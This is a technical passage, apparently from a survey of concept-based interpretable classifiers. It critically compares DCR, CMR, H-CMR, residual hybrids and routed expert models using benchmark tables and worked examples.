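DCR also recovered known rules on two synthetic tasks, but those rules included every concept, so the networks only had to get each concept's role (positive or negated) right. In the Trigonometry task, the concepts are the signs of three numbers and the label is whether the first two add up to more than zero. The rule counted as correct for a negative sum lists all three signs as negative, although the third number has no effect on the label. Recovering this rule therefore doesn't show that DCR can leave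 out an irrelevant concept.

The rules were mostly stable under small changes to the input. The next table gives the relative change in the explanation, accumulated over increasing perturbation. LIME explains a black box by fitting a simple model around one input, and the ReLU network is the logic explained network from the previous section.

| Model | XOR | Trigonometry | Dot | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
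| DCR | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.165 | 0.000 |
| ReLU network | 0.939 | 0.110 | 0.148 | 0.995 |
| LIME | 0.984 | 0.013 | 0.592 | 1.900 |

DCR's rules changed only on Dot, where the concepts don't determine the label. The test included only perturbations that left the prediction unchanged, so it can't show whether the networks switch to a different rule to produce a different prediction.

### A less favourable comparison

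Debot and colleagues included DCR in their 2024 comparison of label predictors, with much worse results. As before, the scores are percentages:

| Model | Digit addition | Addition without "0" and "1" | Coloured digits | CelebA | Reviews | CUB (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCR | 90.70 | 92.24 | 98.99 | 35.65 | 67.30 | 50.00 |
| Decision tree | 96.73 | 77.63 | 99.44 | 49.60 | 83.15 | 51.83 |
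| Neural head on concept embeddings | 92.44 | 92.94 | 99.32 | 65.44 | 83.30 | 57.03 |

The tasks differ from the original ones. On CelebA, a model had to get three attributes right at once, and the concepts were the same in training and testing. Barbiero and colleagues used CUB only to study rule length and running time, so they report no accuracy for it.

The settings differ too. Debot and colleagues used hard concepts, multiplication for AND and τ = 10. Multiplication works badly for long rules. If 112 literals each have a value of 0.95, their product is 0.003, while their minimum is 0.95. The AUC was exactly 50 in all three runs, as it would be if the model gave every bird the same score. Products close to zero may be the reason.

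The review results also suggest that the settings matter. *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2024) used the Gödel operators and a different language model on the same collection of restaurant reviews, and DCR reached 87.2%. DCR can evidently work well, but a designer can't assume it will beat a decision tree without tuning.

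### Same concepts, different rules

Barbiero and colleagues describe DCR's decisions as totally interpretable. Evaluating a rule fits that description, because a person can do it with pencil and paper. But neural networks choose the rule from embeddings, so two inputs with the same concept truth values can get different rules.

Suppose a yellow pepper has exactly the truth values of the banana in the first table. DCR can still tell the two apart if their embeddings differ:

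| Photograph | Rule for "banana" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | yellow AND NOT round | 0.8 |
| Yellow pepper | yellow AND round | 0.2 |

Both labels and both evaluations are correct, but the explanation for the pepper is that it isn't round enough to be a banana. The networks had to recognise the pepper first and then produce a rule that it doesn't satisfy.

This can happen even when the concepts are complete and every rule looks sensible. XOR, the staircase lamp problem, is one of the tasks on which DCR recovered the known rules, and each rule contained both switches. When only switch b is up, the rule for "lit" must be "NOT a AND b". When both are down, the rule for "lit" must be false, so at least one switch has to appear without a negation. If that switch is a, then a is negated in the first rule but not in the second, even though it is down in both cases. The role network takes only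 a's embedding as input, so that embedding must also contain the position of b. If the switch without a negation is b, the same argument applies, using the case where only a is up. DCR therefore needs leakage between concepts to solve this task.

The comparison by Debot and colleagues gives direct evidence that DCR uses information from outside the concepts. On digit addition without the concepts for 0 and 1, DCR scored 92%, while heads that use only the true hard concepts can score at most 82%. At least part of DCR's accuracy must therefore come from the choice of rule.

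Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, classify the generated rule as a side channel for this reason. In their example, an input has five concepts, all true, and the networks produce the rule "c₁ AND c₂ AND c₃ AND c₄ AND c₅". The rules "c₁ AND c₂", "c₁" and the empty rule would all have given the same label, and a person has no way to know why the networks produced the longest one. With the empty rule, the networks make the prediction without the concepts.

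They also tested how much DCR depends on generating a separate rule for each example by replacing the generated rule with one that the input can't influence. A single fixed conjunction is no more powerful than a linear head. For example, "yellow AND NOT round" is true exactly when yellow − round − 0.5 is positive. On digit addition, DCR was accurate when it depended on the generated rules and inaccurate otherwise.

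### The stated limits and the defence

Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that DCR's global behaviour may not be directly interpretable and that the pooled rules may not match the model's exact reasoning. They add that rules can become long when many concepts are needed to separate two classes, and that the method requires good concept embeddings. They reply that long rules are rare in current benchmarks and that the pooled rules approximate the model well enough to match known relationships. They recommend DCR when readability is essential and simpler readable models fail, and consider logistic regression sufficient for easy tasks.

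*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller defence. It calls a system interpretable to a user who can interact with it and accurately predict its outputs, and argues that each step can be readable without the steps before it. A person can use a thermostat without knowing how its electronics work. In the paper's example, a thermostat has 365 knobs, but only one works each day and a light shows which, so the user never has to think about more than one at a time. Similarly, a person can follow a rule about yellowness without knowing how the network detected "yellow", so they shouldn't need to know how the rule was generated either.

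The comparison with concepts is only partly convincing. A person can check "yellow" against the photograph but has nothing to check the role of "round" against. The result of applying the definition also depends on whether the person has seen the rule. Someone who has seen it can forecast the output, but the networks have usually determined the answer by then. Before seeing it, even someone who knows every truth value can't forecast the label. Debot and Marra, who both co-wrote *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, now argue that a rule with a simple form is still uninterpretable if nothing ties the choice of that rule to a human meaning.

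DCR is therefore readable locally in a limited sense, but not globally. Debot and colleagues note that nobody can verify its behaviour in advance or add an expert's rule, but that both become possible if the networks have to select from a fixed set of rules. A designer who uses DCR can group the training examples by their true/false concept values and count the different rules within each group. Many different rules in one group mean that the networks are using information the rules don't show.

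DCR uses the embeddings of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, in which changing a concept's probability also changes its embedding. If a person intervenes by correcting "round", the networks may generate a new rule, so the person can't rely on the old rule to predict what the correction will do.

### Generating linear weights instead

De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues apply the same idea to a linear head. For each input, networks generate a weight for every concept and a constant for every class. The score for class i is

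yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ + bᵢ,

where wᵢⱼ depends on the embedding of concept j and lies between −1 and 1, and bᵢ depends on all the embeddings. Each weight is the difference between two sigmoid outputs, which makes weights near zero more common. The researchers compared this variant with DCR and other models on three collections of texts. Accuracies are in percent:

| Model | Restaurant reviews | MultiEmotions-IT | Drug reviews |
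|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear head | 71.4 | 42.7 | 34.6 |
| Decision tree | 77.2 | 65.0 | 47.2 |
| Generated rule (DCR) | 87.2 | 76.3 | 65.4 |
| Generated weights | 89.3 | 73.3 | 63.3 |
| Black box | 88.8 | 75.7 | 63.7 |

Both kinds of generated predictor come close to the black box or beat it. The fixed linear head's results varied by 7 to 10 points between runs, so the tree is the better baseline.

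One restaurant review praises the food but complains of feeling rushed. Both models correctly classify it as positive. The linear explanation is "+1 good food", while DCR's rule is "good food AND NOT good service". Taken literally, the rule makes poor service a condition for a positive review. It accurately describes this review but is a bad guide to what counts in a restaurant's favour. De Santis and colleagues had not yet tested either kind of explanation with users.

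The linear explanation is also easier to misread because a weight of +1 on "good food" looks like a general fact about the model, as it would be in an ordinary linear head, but applies only to this review. De Santis and colleagues include a generated constant so that a class can get a positive score when every concept is absent, but the networks could also put the whole answer in that constant and set all the weights to zero. An explanation that lists only the concept weights would then be empty, so it should always show the constant as well.

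*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) also generates a weight from each concept's embedding, and describes the result as preserving interpretability locally while overcoming the bottleneck. Overcoming the bottleneck is a problem for readability, because the extra information gets through in weights that a person can read but can't predict.

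## Choosing from a learned set of rules

The Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), which Debot and colleagues introduced in 2024, also evaluates one logic rule per input. Unlike DCR, it selects the rule from a fixed rulebook that a person can read before the model processes any input.

### The selector and the rulebook

Each rule is a conjunction that gives every concept one of three roles: positive (P), negative (N) or irrelevant (I). With the concepts in the order "soft", "round", "yellow", the rule "yellow AND NOT round" is (I, N, P). Each label has its own rulebook. If c stands for the concepts and r for the rule, the model for one label is

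p(y, r, c | x) = p(y | c, r) · p(r | x) · p(c | x).

The last factor is the concept predictor. The middle factor is the selector, a neural network that usually takes features of the input itself and gives each rule a probability. The first factor has no learned parts and is 1 if evaluating the rule on the concepts gives y, and 0 otherwise.

The model learns the rulebook together with everything else. It stores each rule as a vector, and a small network decodes the vector into probabilities for the three roles of each concept, so gradient descent can change the rules gradually. Debot and colleagues also reset the selector every 10 to 40 passes through the data, to help it escape poor solutions. After training, they keep only the most likely role for each concept. The prediction is then

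p(y = 1 | x) = Σ_s p(s | x) Πᵢ q_si,

where p(s | x) is the selector's probability for rule s. The factor q_si is 1 if concept i is irrelevant in that rule, p(cᵢ | x) if it is positive and 1 − p(cᵢ | x) if it is negative.

Suppose the rulebook for "banana" contains "yellow" and "yellow AND NOT round", and the selector gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. If a photograph's concept probabilities are 0.95 for "yellow" and 0.10 for "round", the score for "banana" is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.87.

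Debot and colleagues used hard concepts in their experiments, so every rule was either true or false and the score was the total probability of the true ones. The most probable rule doesn't always determine the prediction. If three rules have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and only the first is false, the score is 0.6 and the model predicts "yes". An explanation should therefore include the selector's probabilities as well as the top rule.

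### Verifying a rulebook

With hard concepts, a person can work out what the banana rulebook allows without knowing anything about the selector:

| "yellow" | "round" | Rule "yellow" | Rule "yellow AND NOT round" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | false | false | never banana |
| 0 | 1 | false | false | never banana |
| 1 | 0 | true | true | always banana |
| 1 | 1 | true | false | depends on the selector |

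Both rules contain "yellow", so the model can't label a fruit a banana unless it has predicted "yellow". To prove this automatically, write c₁ for "yellow", c₂ for "round" and s₁ and s₂ for the selection of each rule. The label predictor becomes the formula

(s₁ XOR s₂) AND (y ⇔ (s₁ AND c₁) OR (s₂ AND c₁ AND NOT c₂)).

A program then checks that "y implies c₁" holds in every case where this formula is true. Debot and colleagues used a simple checker that tries all the cases, and they point to standard verification tools for larger rulebooks.

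The third row of the table holds only for hard concepts. If "yellow" has a probability of 0.6 and "round" 0.4, thresholding labels the fruit yellow and not round, but the longer rule scores only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the model answers "no" if the selector picks that rule. The guarantees also apply only to predicted concepts, so a proof that bananas are always yellow doesn't help if the concept predictor mistakes a green fruit for a yellow one.

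On CelebA, with 12 concepts, Debot and colleagues verified that the model never labels a bald person as having wavy hair. To prove this, they had to assume that one of the three rules for wavy hair can never be true. That rule requires all 12 concepts at once, including both "bald" and "blond hair".

Under the same assumption, one can also prove from their rulebook that the model never labels a bald person male. The rulebook for "male" has three rules. One again requires all 12 concepts, one is "NOT bald AND NOT blond hair", and one is a longer version of that second rule with five more absent features. Debot and colleagues do not mention this error, but anyone who reads the three rules can find it before using the model.

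### Why the selector can produce any answer

Debot and colleagues prove that CMR can match any yes/no classifier, whatever the concepts are. The proof needs only three rules: "always true", in which every concept is irrelevant, "all concepts true" and "all concepts false". The selector can then produce either answer for any input:

1. To answer "yes", it selects "always true".
2. To answer "no" when at least one concept is false, it selects "all concepts true".
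3. To answer "no" when every concept is true, it selects "all concepts false".

*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* shows, for a later version of the model, that two rules are enough for the selector to give either answer whatever the concept values are. If the rulebook contains "soft" and "NOT soft", the selector can answer "yes" by picking whichever rule is true and "no" by picking the other. The stated reason for classifying an object as a banana can therefore be either that it is soft or that it is not.

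This freedom lets CMR stay accurate when the concept list is incomplete. It is also the design's main weakness, because with such a rulebook the selector is an ordinary black-box classifier and the concepts explain nothing. Debot and colleagues acknowledge that the selector would then act as a proxy for the label, and that CMR's interpretability depends entirely on the rules it learns.

A single rulebook also can't provide both verification and universality. To match any classifier, it must allow both answers for every combination of concept values, but a guarantee about the label requires excluding one answer for at least one combination. The banana rulebook guarantees that an accepted fruit is yellow only because the selector has no way to accept one that isn't.

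The CelebA rulebook for "male" is close to the useless extreme. For anyone who is neither bald nor blond, the rule "NOT bald AND NOT blond hair" is true and the rule that requires all 12 concepts is false. The selector can therefore give either answer for these people by choosing between these rules, and it must use the photograph to tell men from women.

### Encouraging rules that describe the input

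To discourage such rulebooks, Debot and colleagues add a factor to the training objective that rewards rules for resembling the examples that select them. Once the roles are definite, the factor for each concept is 1 if its role matches the concept's value, 0 if it contradicts it and 0.5 if the concept is irrelevant. The model multiplies these over all the concepts. For two bananas, one soft and one firm, the results are:

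| Rule | Soft banana | Firm banana | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "soft AND yellow AND NOT round" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "yellow AND NOT round" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "always true" | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.016 |

If the model selects the same rule for both bananas, the best rule lists the concepts they share and leaves out softness. Debot and colleagues call such a rule a prototype. The rule "always true" does worst among the rules that fit both bananas, and its disadvantage grows with the number of shared concepts.

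The factor applies only to positive examples. To reject a cherry, the selector can pick any rule that evaluates to false, however little it resembles a cherry, so explanations of "no" answers may be meaningless. Debot and colleagues list this focus on positive explanations as a limitation.

Even for positive examples, the factor is only an incentive. On restaurant reviews, the rulebooks for "positive" and "negative" each contain the rule "always true" and at least one rule that requires the food to be good, bad and unmentioned at the same time. The selector's choice of rule can therefore lead to either answer for any review, so the rulebooks guarantee nothing about the prediction. Another rule for "positive" requires bad food, service that isn't good and no mention of noise.

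Three warning signs in a learned set of rules are a rule with no conditions, a rule whose conditions exclude each other, and a pair of rules that differ only in whether one concept is negated. An inspector can also evaluate every rule on each training example. The concepts determine the answer when all the rules agree, but otherwise it depends on the selector.

### Accuracy and what the selector adds

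The table compares CMR with the black box from the earlier comparison of label predictors. The scores are percentages, and the last row gives the maximum number of rules per label:

| | Digit addition | Addition without "0" and "1" | Coloured digits | CelebA | Reviews | CUB (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMR | 97.25 | 94.65 | 99.12 | 63.17 | 85.14 | 60.07 |
| Black box | 83.26 | 83.26 | 99.19 | 65.33 | 88.67 | 64.07 |
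| Rules | 20 | 20 | 6 | 5 | 15 | 3 |

CMR scores within about 4 points of the black box on every task and beats it on digit addition. On CelebA, heads that received only hard concepts scored about 50%, so roughly 13 points of CMR's 63% probably come from information that the selector takes from the photograph.

The selector can supply information missing from the concepts, as it does in digit addition without the concepts for 0 and 1. No head limited to the true hard concepts can exceed 82% accuracy, but CMR reached 95%. Its rulebooks for the sums 3 and 4 both contain a rule that is true when a single 3 is the only digit the concepts can describe, so the rule fits both 0 + 3 and 1 + 3. To classify 0 + 3 correctly, the selector has to pick this rule for the sum 3 and a false rule, such as "2 AND 2", for the sum 4. The explanation "one digit is a 3" is correct, but the reason for choosing 3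 over 4 is hidden in the selector.

Debot and colleagues also removed concepts from CelebA step by step. CMR's accuracy stayed high even when only one was left, while the accuracy of heads that use only the concepts fell sharply. But the rulebook for that single concept, "five o'clock shadow", contains exactly the rules from the proof: "always true", "shadow" and "NOT shadow". They agree that these rules aren't meaningful. High accuracy in this test therefore shows that the selector works as a black box, not that the model is readable.

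CMR learns better rules when the concepts are complete. In every run, it found all the correct rules for digit addition and for coloured digits. For coloured digits, it learned five rules for "even", one per digit, and marked both colours as irrelevant. On digit addition, the selector received only the concept predictions, so it could not use the rest of the image. This is a sensible choice whenever the concept list is complete. Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones raised accuracy to 100%.

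However, some settings, including the size of the rulebook, were chosen partly by looking at the learned rules. A designer who doesn't know the correct rules can reject an obviously bad rulebook, but can't tune the model towards the correct one in the same way.

Rules can also be very long. One rule for the sooty albatross in CUB requires 19 concepts to be present and the other 93 to be absent, so one wrong concept makes it false. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis et al.) keeps the selector but replaces the logic rules with a fixed set of linear heads or short formulas, and reports gains of up to 65% over logic rules when there are many concepts.

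They also prove that enough linear heads can approximate any continuous function of the concepts. If M heads each cover an equal share of the possible concept values, the error for a smooth function of n concepts is at most proportional to 1/M^(2/n). Halving this bound takes 2^(n/2) times as many heads, or 32 times as many for ten concepts. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the set of rules will be short enough to read.

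### Adding and editing rules

A fixed rulebook lets an expert change the label predictor directly. The expert can add a rule during training, and the selector then learns when to use it. Debot and colleagues tested this on digit addition with at most nine rules per sum, one too few to give each of the ten pairs of digits that add up to 9 its own rule. Under this limit, CMR learned some rules that covered several pairs. One rule for the sum 3 treated four digit concepts as irrelevant and negated all the others, so it was true of both 1 + 2 and 3 + 0.

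The researchers then added all but one of the missing correct rules and continued training. For example, after they added "1 AND 2", the old rule turned into "3 AND 0". In every run, the learned rules converged to the correct ones. This is an easy test of expert help, because the researchers supplied nearly all the missing rules.

The added rules can also come from another model. On reviews, Debot and colleagues gave CMR only the rules from a decision tree, and it was more accurate than the tree. For the same concept values, the selector can turn the tree's "yes" into a "no" by choosing a false rule when another is true, but it can't do the reverse, because all the rules are false when the tree's answer is "no". Letting CMR learn 15 more rules raised its accuracy further.

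Debot and Marra found a stronger reason to import rules. CMR can express a good rulebook that ordinary training fails to find. They removed the selector's influence by joining all of CMR's rules with OR, and trained without the factor that rewards prototypes. On digit addition, CMR could be accurate or independent of the selector, but not both. When they added rules from a decision tree and let CMR learn three more, it achieved both almost perfectly.

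An expert can also edit a rule by forbidding a concept from having a particular role. For example, setting the probabilities of both the positive and negative roles to zero makes the concept irrelevant. Debot and colleagues suggest using this to remove bias, but it changes only the rules. If a model screens job applicants and "male" is irrelevant in every rule, a selector that receives the applicant's photograph can still choose different rules for men and women.

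Adding a rule can't impose a requirement either, because the selector may choose a different rule. To guarantee that every banana is yellow, the expert has to make "yellow" positive in every rule for "banana" that can be true.

### Rules that link concepts to each other

CMR's rules explain only the label, and a neural network still predicts each concept separately. In 2025, *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning* extended the rules to the concepts themselves. In its model, H-CMR, a network predicts a few source concepts and an embedding of the input. The model then predicts each remaining concept i from other concepts, called its parents:

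p(cᵢ = 1) = Σ_k p(Sᵢ = k | e, parents) · ℓ_k(parents).

Here e is the embedding, Sᵢ is the choice of rule, and ℓ_k is 1 if rule k is true of the parents and 0 otherwise. The model thresholds each predicted concept at 50% before using it in the next rule. To prevent circular definitions, it learns an order for the concepts and lets each rule use only earlier concepts. The label can come last in this order.

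In the bird data, one learned rule for "black throat" is "NOT yellow throat". A rule from CIFAR-10 derives "hooves" from "long neck". Neither rule is true in general. For example, a bird without a yellow throat may have a white one. According to the paper, a rule has to be right only for the inputs where it is selected. But the selector uses the embedding, so it can produce any answer for a concept that has both "parent" and "NOT parent" as rules. A list of such rules shows which links the model may use, but not when it uses them.

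When concepts are linked, an intervention on one can also correct others. If a person sets "yellow throat" to true, the rule "NOT yellow throat" becomes false, which can correct "black throat". The selector also receives the change, so the rule may change, as in DCR.

On CUB, digit addition, CIFAR-10 and a synthetic dataset in which most concepts are noisy XORs of others, H-CMR predicted concepts about as accurately as the other models. Interventions improved H-CMR much more than they improved a network that predicts concepts independently, and at least as much as they improved two other models that link concepts. However, the main intervention test corrected concepts in the order given by H-CMR's own learned graph. When concepts were corrected in a random order on CUB, one of those two models, the Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Model, did better than H-CMR.

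Experts can supply rules here too. On digit addition, H-CMR stayed accurate with far fewer concept labels when it was given rules defining 18 concepts in terms of ten others. With these rules, a label on a defined concept, such as a sum, can help train the digit concepts.

Most of the H-CMR experiments left out the label, so there is less evidence about H-CMR as a label predictor. In the one experiment that measured label accuracy, which used digit addition, H-CMR stayed accurate when the researchers reduced the concept set, as CMR did on CelebA. This result is ambiguous in the same way, because the selector can make up for the missing concepts. H-CMR also gives a person far more to read. With five rules for each of CUB's 112 concepts, the rulebook can contain 560 rules, not counting those for the species.

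## Sending hard examples to a black box

A rule selector can make what is really a black-box decision but present it as a readable rule, as CMR's selector sometimes does. Hybrid models keep the black box separate, so a person can see that it is there. In an additive hybrid, every prediction includes a black-box term, so the concepts never fully explain a prediction. In a routed hybrid, each input goes either to a readable predictor or to the black box, so some predictions have a full explanation and the rest have none.

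### Adding a black-box term to every prediction

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced an additive hybrid that starts from a trained network. They fit a sparse linear head to concept scores computed from the network's features z, and freeze it. They then fit a second linear predictor r, called the residual, directly to the features. The score for each class is

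f(c) + r(z).

Suppose the concepts give a yellow pepper a banana score of 1.4 and the residual adds −2.0, for a total of −0.6. The model correctly rejects the pepper, although the concepts alone would predict a banana. Because the researchers freeze the head first, its weights are the same with and without the residual, but they acknowledge that a concept's net effect may still differ. Anyone can remove the residual from the finished model to see what the concepts alone would predict.

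The scores below are percentages. They are accuracies for the first three datasets and AUC for the two sets of skin lesions, which the models classify as benign or malignant using eight concepts:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | HAM10000 | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 77.7 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 94.7 | 73.6 |
| Concepts plus residual | 87.1 | 68.0 | 61.0 | 96.2 | 80.1 |
| Original network | 88.8 | 70.1 | 61.2 | 96.3 | 82.1 |

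The residual r recovers most of the lost accuracy, but this is weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful. The concept term is a linear function of the features, so r can cancel it and add any other linear classifier on the same features. On the CIFAR datasets, the original model was itself a linear classifier on those features, so a hybrid with meaningless concepts could match the original model just as well.

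Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared predictions with and without the residual, and report that it changes them only to correct mistakes. They also warn that the residual may dominate the prediction when the concepts are insufficient. This is likely on CIFAR-100, where the residual adds 16 points of accuracy.

A residual can also make edits to the model less effective. In one experiment, every training photograph of a table included a dog, but the test photographs of tables did not. The researchers removed the weight of "dog" for the class "table" and scaled up the remaining weights. Over ten such cases, this raised accuracy by 9.3 points without a residual but only 5.8 with one, probably because the residual still relied on the presence of a dog. When 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove in a similar experiment, the gains were almost equal, at 9.9 and 9.4 points.

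Interventions don't change the residual. If a person corrects "round", the concept term changes by the same amount whatever r is. This fits a finding in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), which added residuals to post-hoc models that had responded poorly to interventions. The residuals slightly improved accuracy before any correction, but accuracy rose no more steeply than it had without them as people corrected more concepts.

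### Measuring reliance on the side channel

The residual is a side channel, and the size of its weights doesn't show how often it determines the label. Debot and Marra measure this by running a model in two modes. The default mode is the ordinary model, and the bottleneck mode replaces the side channel's value with one that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which both modes predict the same label.

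For the yellow pepper, suppose the average residual is −0.1. The default score is −0.6 and the bottleneck score is 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3, so the two modes disagree. If they agree on 850 of 1,000 test photographs, their agreement score is 85%.

A score from a test set is an estimate. Debot and Marra give the example of a 60% score on 1,000 inputs, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. The inequality they cite gives a wider interval, about 56% to 64%.

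They tested five designs on CelebA and digit addition, including concept embeddings, DCR, CMR, and models that feed unnamed values to a linear or neural head. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even on digit addition, where a neural head could have predicted the label from the concepts alone.

A simple head can make the model rely more on the side channel. In the staircase lamp example, a linear head can't predict the lamp's state from the two switches alone, but the side channel can supply two extra values, "a is up and b is down" and "b is up and a is down". The head then only has to check whether either is true. Its weights are easy to read, but they apply to unnamed values that already combine the two switches.

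Debot and Marra therefore separate two requirements. The function that produces the label should be readable, and so should every input to it. A linear head that puts all its weight on one unnamed value meets only the first requirement, while a neural head that receives only concepts meets only the second.

Like DCR and CMR, the model with a linear head could be accurate on digit addition or independent of its side channel, but not both. This is partly due to the output layer. Debot and Marra gave each sum its own sigmoid, but a linear head can add perfectly with a softmax.

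They add a training penalty on the difference between the two modes' predictions to reduce the reliance. A designer can then choose how much accuracy to give up. On CelebA, where the labels were "male", "young" and "attractive", the most accurate linear model scored 84.9% without the penalty and 84.8% with it. Many of its largest weights for "young" were on unnamed values without the penalty, while the largest were on concepts such as "gray hair" with it. The penalty also made models respond more to interventions.

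*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead uses dropout, which switches off the whole side channel at random during training. The model learns to work without the channel, so a user can leave it off afterwards. In Debot and Marra's comparison on CelebA, dropout reduced reliance on the side channel less than their penalty did.

The independence score also has weaknesses. If 95% of inputs have the label "no", a model can score highly just because both modes usually predict "no". For digit addition, Debot and Marra avoid this by requiring all 19 outputs to match. An average side-channel value may also be unlike any value the head was trained on, which can cause disagreements unrelated to missing information. The score counts everything that passes through the concepts as readable, so it can't detect leakage. Debot and Marra use hard concepts to limit this problem.

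*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* measures reliance as the model's accuracy minus the accuracy recoverable from its displayed concept scores. This difference, which the paper calls the bypass gap, was largest for concept embeddings.

### Letting a correction change the residual

A fixed residual can contradict a corrected concept. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this by predicting the concepts and the residual values together. For each image, the network outputs a mean for every logit and a covariance for every pair. When a person corrects a concept, the model updates the other logits using the standard formula for a conditional Gaussian distribution. With one concept c and one residual value r, the updated mean is

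μ_r + (Σ_rc / Σ_cc)(c′ − μ_c),

where μ_c and μ_r are the predicted means, Σ_rc is the covariance, Σ_cc is the concept's variance and c′ is the corrected logit.

Suppose a banana is photographed end-on, the model gives it a "round" logit of 2, and a person corrects the logit to −3. If a residual logit has a mean of 1 and a covariance of 0.4 with the "round" logit, whose variance is 1, the residual's mean becomes 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1. The residual probably encoded some of the same evidence about shape, and the correction reverses it.

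The researchers also add a second label loss like Espinosa Zarlenga's, using the true concepts and the updated residual. They tested the model on CUB with 22 of the 112 concepts, and on AwA2, a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 9 of its 85 concepts. Accuracies are in percent:

| Model | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts only | 47.9 | 68.2 |
| Linked concepts, no residual | 49.0 | 68.4 |
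| Linked concepts and residual | 68.2 | 91.8 |
| Black box | 64.8 | 92.5 |
| Linear head on true concepts | 84.9 | 76.2 |

On AwA2, the hybrid is more accurate than a linear head that receives the true values of the nine concepts, so it probably gets much of its accuracy from information outside those concepts. On CUB, correcting all 22 concepts raised the hybrid's accuracy above 90%.

These results used 20 residual values. With 500 values and no second label loss, correcting concepts on CUB barely changed the accuracy, because the head could predict the label from the residual alone. With the second loss, corrections worked about equally well with 20 and 500 values.

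Marcou and colleagues point out that a concept and a residual value can rise and fall together across images while their covariance for any single image is close to zero. Correcting the concept then leaves the residual almost unchanged. Even when the updating works, the head uses 20 unnamed values, so a person can correct the model without being able to explain its predictions.

### Routing inputs to readable experts

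Routing avoids mixing the two kinds of evidence. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, describe a method they call "route, interpret, repeat". It splits a trained black box into several readable models, called experts, and a remainder:

1. Compute concept scores from the black box's features.
2. Train a selector and an expert together. The selector is a small neural network that takes the concept scores and gives the probability of sending the input to the expert. The expert learns to reproduce the black box's output on the inputs it receives.
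3. Set a coverage target, such as 20% of the inputs, and penalise the selector if it sends the expert fewer. Otherwise the selector could keep the loss low by sending only a few easy inputs.
4. Subtract the expert's output from the black box's. Retrain the last layers of the black box to match this difference on the inputs the expert didn't take. The result is the next black box.
5. Repeat with the new black box until the experts cover at least 90% of the inputs or the accuracy of what is left falls below 70%.

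The experts are entropy-based networks, from which the method extracts logic rules. If πₖ(c) is the output of the k-th selector, the probability that an input reaches expert k in training is

πₖ(c) × (1 − π₁(c)) × … × (1 − πₖ₋₁(c)).

If two selectors output 0.3 and 0.8 for an input, the first expert receives it with probability 0.3, the second with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the final black box with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. After training, each selector makes a yes/no choice with a threshold of 0.5, so this input always goes to the second expert.

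The next table compares the result with the additive hybrid. ViT is a vision transformer, a larger image network than ResNet-101. The last task is to detect fluid around the lungs in chest x-rays. Scores are accuracies in percent for CUB and AwA2 and AUC for the rest:

| Dataset | Experts | Coverage | Experts, covered inputs | Experts plus final black box | Additive hybrid | Original black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
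| CUB (ResNet-101) | 6 | 90% | 86 | 84 | 85 | 88 |
| CUB (ViT) | 6 | 95% | 91 | 90 | 91 | 92 |
| AwA2 (ResNet-101) | 4 | 91% | 87 | 86 | 87 | 89 |
| AwA2 (ViT) | 6 | 94% | 97 | 94 | 98 | 99 |
| HAM10000 | 6 | 90% | 95 | 92 | 95 | 96 |
| ISIC | 6 | 94% | 84 | 82 | 79 | 85 |
| Chest x-rays | 3 | 98% | 87 | 86 | 87 | 91 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the experts don't compromise the black box's performance. Their comparison favours the experts, because the experts are scored only on the inputs they accepted, while the black box is scored on all inputs. Ghosh and colleagues also found that the black box does poorly on the inputs the experts rejected, so it must do better than its overall average on the accepted ones.

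The final black box seems to be a weak part of the design. For AwA2 with the ViT, the scores in the table imply that it gets only about half of its 6% of inputs right. The original black box is wrong on about 1% of all inputs, so even if all those mistakes fell within that 6%, it would get about five in six of those inputs right. Sending them to the original black box would therefore have raised overall accuracy from 94% to about 96%. The final black box may do worse because it learned to match a difference between two models.

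Because the experts divide the work, their rules for the same class can differ. For the bay-breasted warbler, one expert's rules include a solid belly pattern, another's a multicoloured back and a third's grey legs. The rules can also show that a network relies on a shortcut. Ghosh and colleagues trained a network to separate waterbirds from landbirds using photographs that showed most waterbirds over water. Its accuracy on waterbirds was 96% over water and 67% over land, and the rule for one misclassified waterbird included "forest". After they removed the background information from the network and trained new experts, accuracy was about 90% in both settings.

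But coverage doesn't measure how readable the explanations are. With ResNet-101 on CUB, the sixth expert used 105 of the 108 concepts. Another expert needed an average of 80 concepts to explain a rhinoceros auklet, compared with 6 for an expert built from the ViT. The selectors are neural networks, so a person can't see why an input went to a particular expert or to the black box.

### Trees that can defer

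In the partially interpretable trees of Schwartz and colleagues, the readable model makes the routing decision too. Each leaf of a decision tree either predicts a label or defers, which means passing the input to a black box. Apart from the penalty on the number of leaves, the objective is to minimise

error + λ × share of inputs deferred.

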